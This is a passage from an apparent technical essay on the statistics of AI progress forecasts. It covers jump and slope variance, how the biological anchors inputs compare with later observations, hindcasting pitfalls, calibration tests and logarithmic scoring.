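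The calculation also assumes that the slope and the jump rate are independent, but more research effort could raise both. If the jump rate is proportional to the slope, the uncompensated probability rises from 8.7 to 9.8 percent.

### How the spread grows with time

Jumps in different years are independent, so their variances add. An error in the slope repeats every year, so the error itself grows in proportion to time and its variance grows with the square of time:

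variance from jumps = λ × t × E[J²]

variance from the slope = t² × Var(g).

For exponential jumps with a mean of 1 OOM, E[J²] is 2, so the first variance is 0.1t. The lognormal prior on the slope has a variance of about 0.058, so the second is 0.058t². Setting them equal gives

t = λ × E[J²] / Var(g) = 0.1 / 0.058 = 1.7 years.

Jumps contribute more of the spread than the slope does before that date, and less afterwards. Farmer and Lafond found the same two powers of time in their forecasts of technology costs, with accumulated yearly shocks in place of jumps.

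If a regime change may raise the growth rate by Δ at a small hazard h, the variance of the extra gain at first grows with the cube of time. It is about h × Δ² × t³ / 3, because the switch must happen before its effect can build up. The table gives the variances in the example, in squared OOM, with a 3 percent hazard of the growth rate moving to 2 OOM a year.

| Years ahead | Jumps | Uncertain slope | Fast regime |
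|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Jumps therefore matter most over short horizons, but the length of that period depends on the width of the slope prior. If the only uncertainty about the slope came from estimating it from 13 yearly changes with noise of 0.39 OOM, the variance of g would be about 0.012. Jumps would then contribute more variance than slope uncertainty for the first 8.5 years, which is longer than the forecast's median.

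Two terms with equal variance can have very different tail probabilities. At 1.7 years, when jumps and the lognormal slope have the same variance, jumps have a 0.4 percent chance of having covered the 4 OOM, about 30 times the chance under the slope. The variance from jumps comes from a few futures with very large gains, while the variance from the slope is spread over many futures with moderate gains. Jumps remain more likely than the slope to cover the 4 OOM until about three and a quarter years, well after the slope's variance has become the larger of the two. A forecaster deciding whether to leave out jumps should compare the tail probabilities at the date of interest.

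### The biological anchors forecast as a test

Data already exist to test the inputs to the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, though it is too early to judge its dates for transformative AI.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* includes John Crox's 2025 comparison of assumed and observed growth, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. Software efficiency grew by 0.48 OOM a year instead of the assumed 0.11, which accounts for about three quarters of the error in the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute. Correcting that input alone would cut the time for effective compute to grow by 12 OOM from 22 years to 13, and correcting the others would save only one more year.

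Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model puts AGI at around 2030, compared with 2040 originally. The new, faster growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the amount of effective compute required, based on his judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

Cotra's forecast seems to have underestimated the steady rate of efficiency improvement rather than missed a breakthrough. The shortfall adds up to about 1.8 orders of magnitude over five years, which a single large jump could also have produced. But the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues found that efficiency improved about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Most of that period came before the forecast, so the faster trend was probably already under way in 2020.

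Cotra started from an image-classifier study that implied growth of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because a transformative system might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. On a log scale, about two thirds of the error came from the study and one third from her adjustment. Alexander attributes the study's low figure to its easy performance target.

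A wide prior on the slope was the most suitable protection, but it needed to be very wide. A lognormal prior centered on growth of 1.3 times a year, with the same proportional width as in the running example, gives a 0.03 percent probability to growth of at least 3 times a year. The Student-t version gives 0.8 percent. If both were centered on the source's own rate of 1.7 times a year, the lognormal would give 3.8 percent and the Student-t 4.2 percent. The fat tail therefore helps a great deal when the center is badly wrong, but hardly at all when the error is moderate.

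The jump process from the running example would have given about a 4 percent chance of being 1.8 OOM ahead after five years. But growth returns to the old rate after a jump, so the forecast would have been right about efficiency in 2025 and wrong again soon afterwards. A switching model has a similar weakness, because it starts every future at the old rate. A static mixture that put some weight on a faster present trend would have worked better.

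None of this is much evidence against breakthroughs. With an annual hazard of 5 percent, the chance of no jump in five years is 78 percent, so even a forecaster who believes in jumps should expect a quiet period after 2020. The comparison also depends on the true rate of progress, which is uncertain, and newer estimates are higher than a factor of 3 per year.

### Hindcasts

A hindcast is a forecast made as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and compared with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond could make 8,212 hindcasts from their records of technology costs, 6,391 of them looking at most 20 years ahead. Many of these overlap, so they contain far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

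The choice of cases can bias a hindcast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost had tended to rise. The selection makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. The results are therefore more reassuring about early surprises than about trends that stall.

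Another problem with hindcasting a jump model is that a forecaster today knows about the transformer and may choose the hazard rate and typical jump size with it in mind. A hindcast from 2016 with those parameters would look impressive but would not be a real prediction. A fair test would need parameters based on events before 2016 or on other fields.

Ho and colleagues tested a related tool that looks for accelerations in AI capability scores as they happen. In their simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all new models sped up. It also gave false alarms in 14 to 54 percent of simulations without any acceleration, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the prior chance of a real acceleration is 3 percent, and the tool never misses one but gives false alarms at the average rate of 38 percent, an alarm raises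 the probability to only about 8 percent. The 2024 acceleration fell just short of the doubling the researchers used as a threshold.

### Tests of forecast intervals

The simplest way to test a forecast's width is to count how often outcomes fall inside its intervals. If a forecaster's 90 percent intervals are right, about one outcome in ten should fall outside them. This test is weak when the sample is small. A forecaster whose 90 percent intervals really contain only 80 percent of outcomes still has a 38 percent chance of missing at most once in ten independent forecasts.

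The probability integral transform uses more of the information. The forecaster records the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If the distributions are right, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Too many near both ends mean the tails were too thin, and too many near one end mean the forecasts were biased toward the other.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* applies this test to forecasts of technology costs. It first rescales the errors for forecast horizon and each technology's volatility, so that forecasts one and ten years ahead can share one chart. AI forecasters could do the same with yearly efficiency gains in many separate tasks, such as image recognition, translation and speech, since a single arrival date yields only one percentile.

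### Logarithmic scores

A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, and forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The score heavily penalizes false certainty. If the goal in the running example is reached within four years, the fixed-slope forecast scores about −25 and the jump forecast −3.5. If it isn't, the fixed-slope forecast scores almost exactly 0 and the jump forecast −0.03. Adding jumps therefore improves the expected score if the true chance of reaching the goal within four years is above about one in 700. This is a good reason to put some probability in the tail, but it barely helps in choosing between 3 and 8 percent, because those two forecasts differ by only 0.05 if the goal isn't reached in that time.

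Scoring each year's growth gives results sooner, but years without a jump provide little evidence about how likely jumps are. The probability of four years without a jump is 82 percent at a 5 percent yearly hazard and 100 percent in a model without jumps, so four such years favor the model without jumps by a factor of only 1.22. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two models would still give the jump model a 45 percent probability. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it would take about 60 years without a jump.

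Even these figures overstate the evidence, because yearly noise can hide small jumps. With noise of 0.15 OOM a year, a jump below 0.3 OOM would be hard to notice, and about a quarter of the example's jumps are that small. Four years without a visible jump then favor the smooth model by a factor of about 1.16.

Pooling many fields would help much more than waiting. Fifty independent series with a 5 percent annual hazard would produce ten jumps in four years on average, with about a one in 22,000 chance of none. But pooling assumes that the fields have similar hazards and that a new method doesn't reach many of them at once. The transformer spread from language to several other fields, so counting it separately in each would overstate the number of independent events.

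### Forecasts with and without a breakthrough term

No published AI forecast appears to report results with and without an explicit breakthrough term. The closest comparisons vary other assumptions, so they don't isolate the effect of a sudden gain in software efficiency. The AI Futures Project compares accelerating with ordinary exponential growth in time horizons, and Brendan Halstead's adjustments to its model add caps and minimum durations to the takeoff.

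The compute-based models don't separate out breakthrough risk either. According to Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the biological anchors report treats algorithmic progress as a steady exponential decline in requirements. Crox saw no reason to add particular breakthroughs or plateaus to Davidson's model in advance.

Some forecasters instead widen the result by hand. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, for example, Marius Hobbhahn put more weight on long timelines in his personal forecast than in his revised model, so readers can't tell from that forecast how much probability he gave to faster algorithms alone.

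Publishing both versions would take little extra work. For a compensated jump model, the forecaster would rerun the simulation with the jump rate set to zero and the drift restored to the full historical trend. Without the restored drift, the version without jumps would also have a slower trend, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of breakthroughs.
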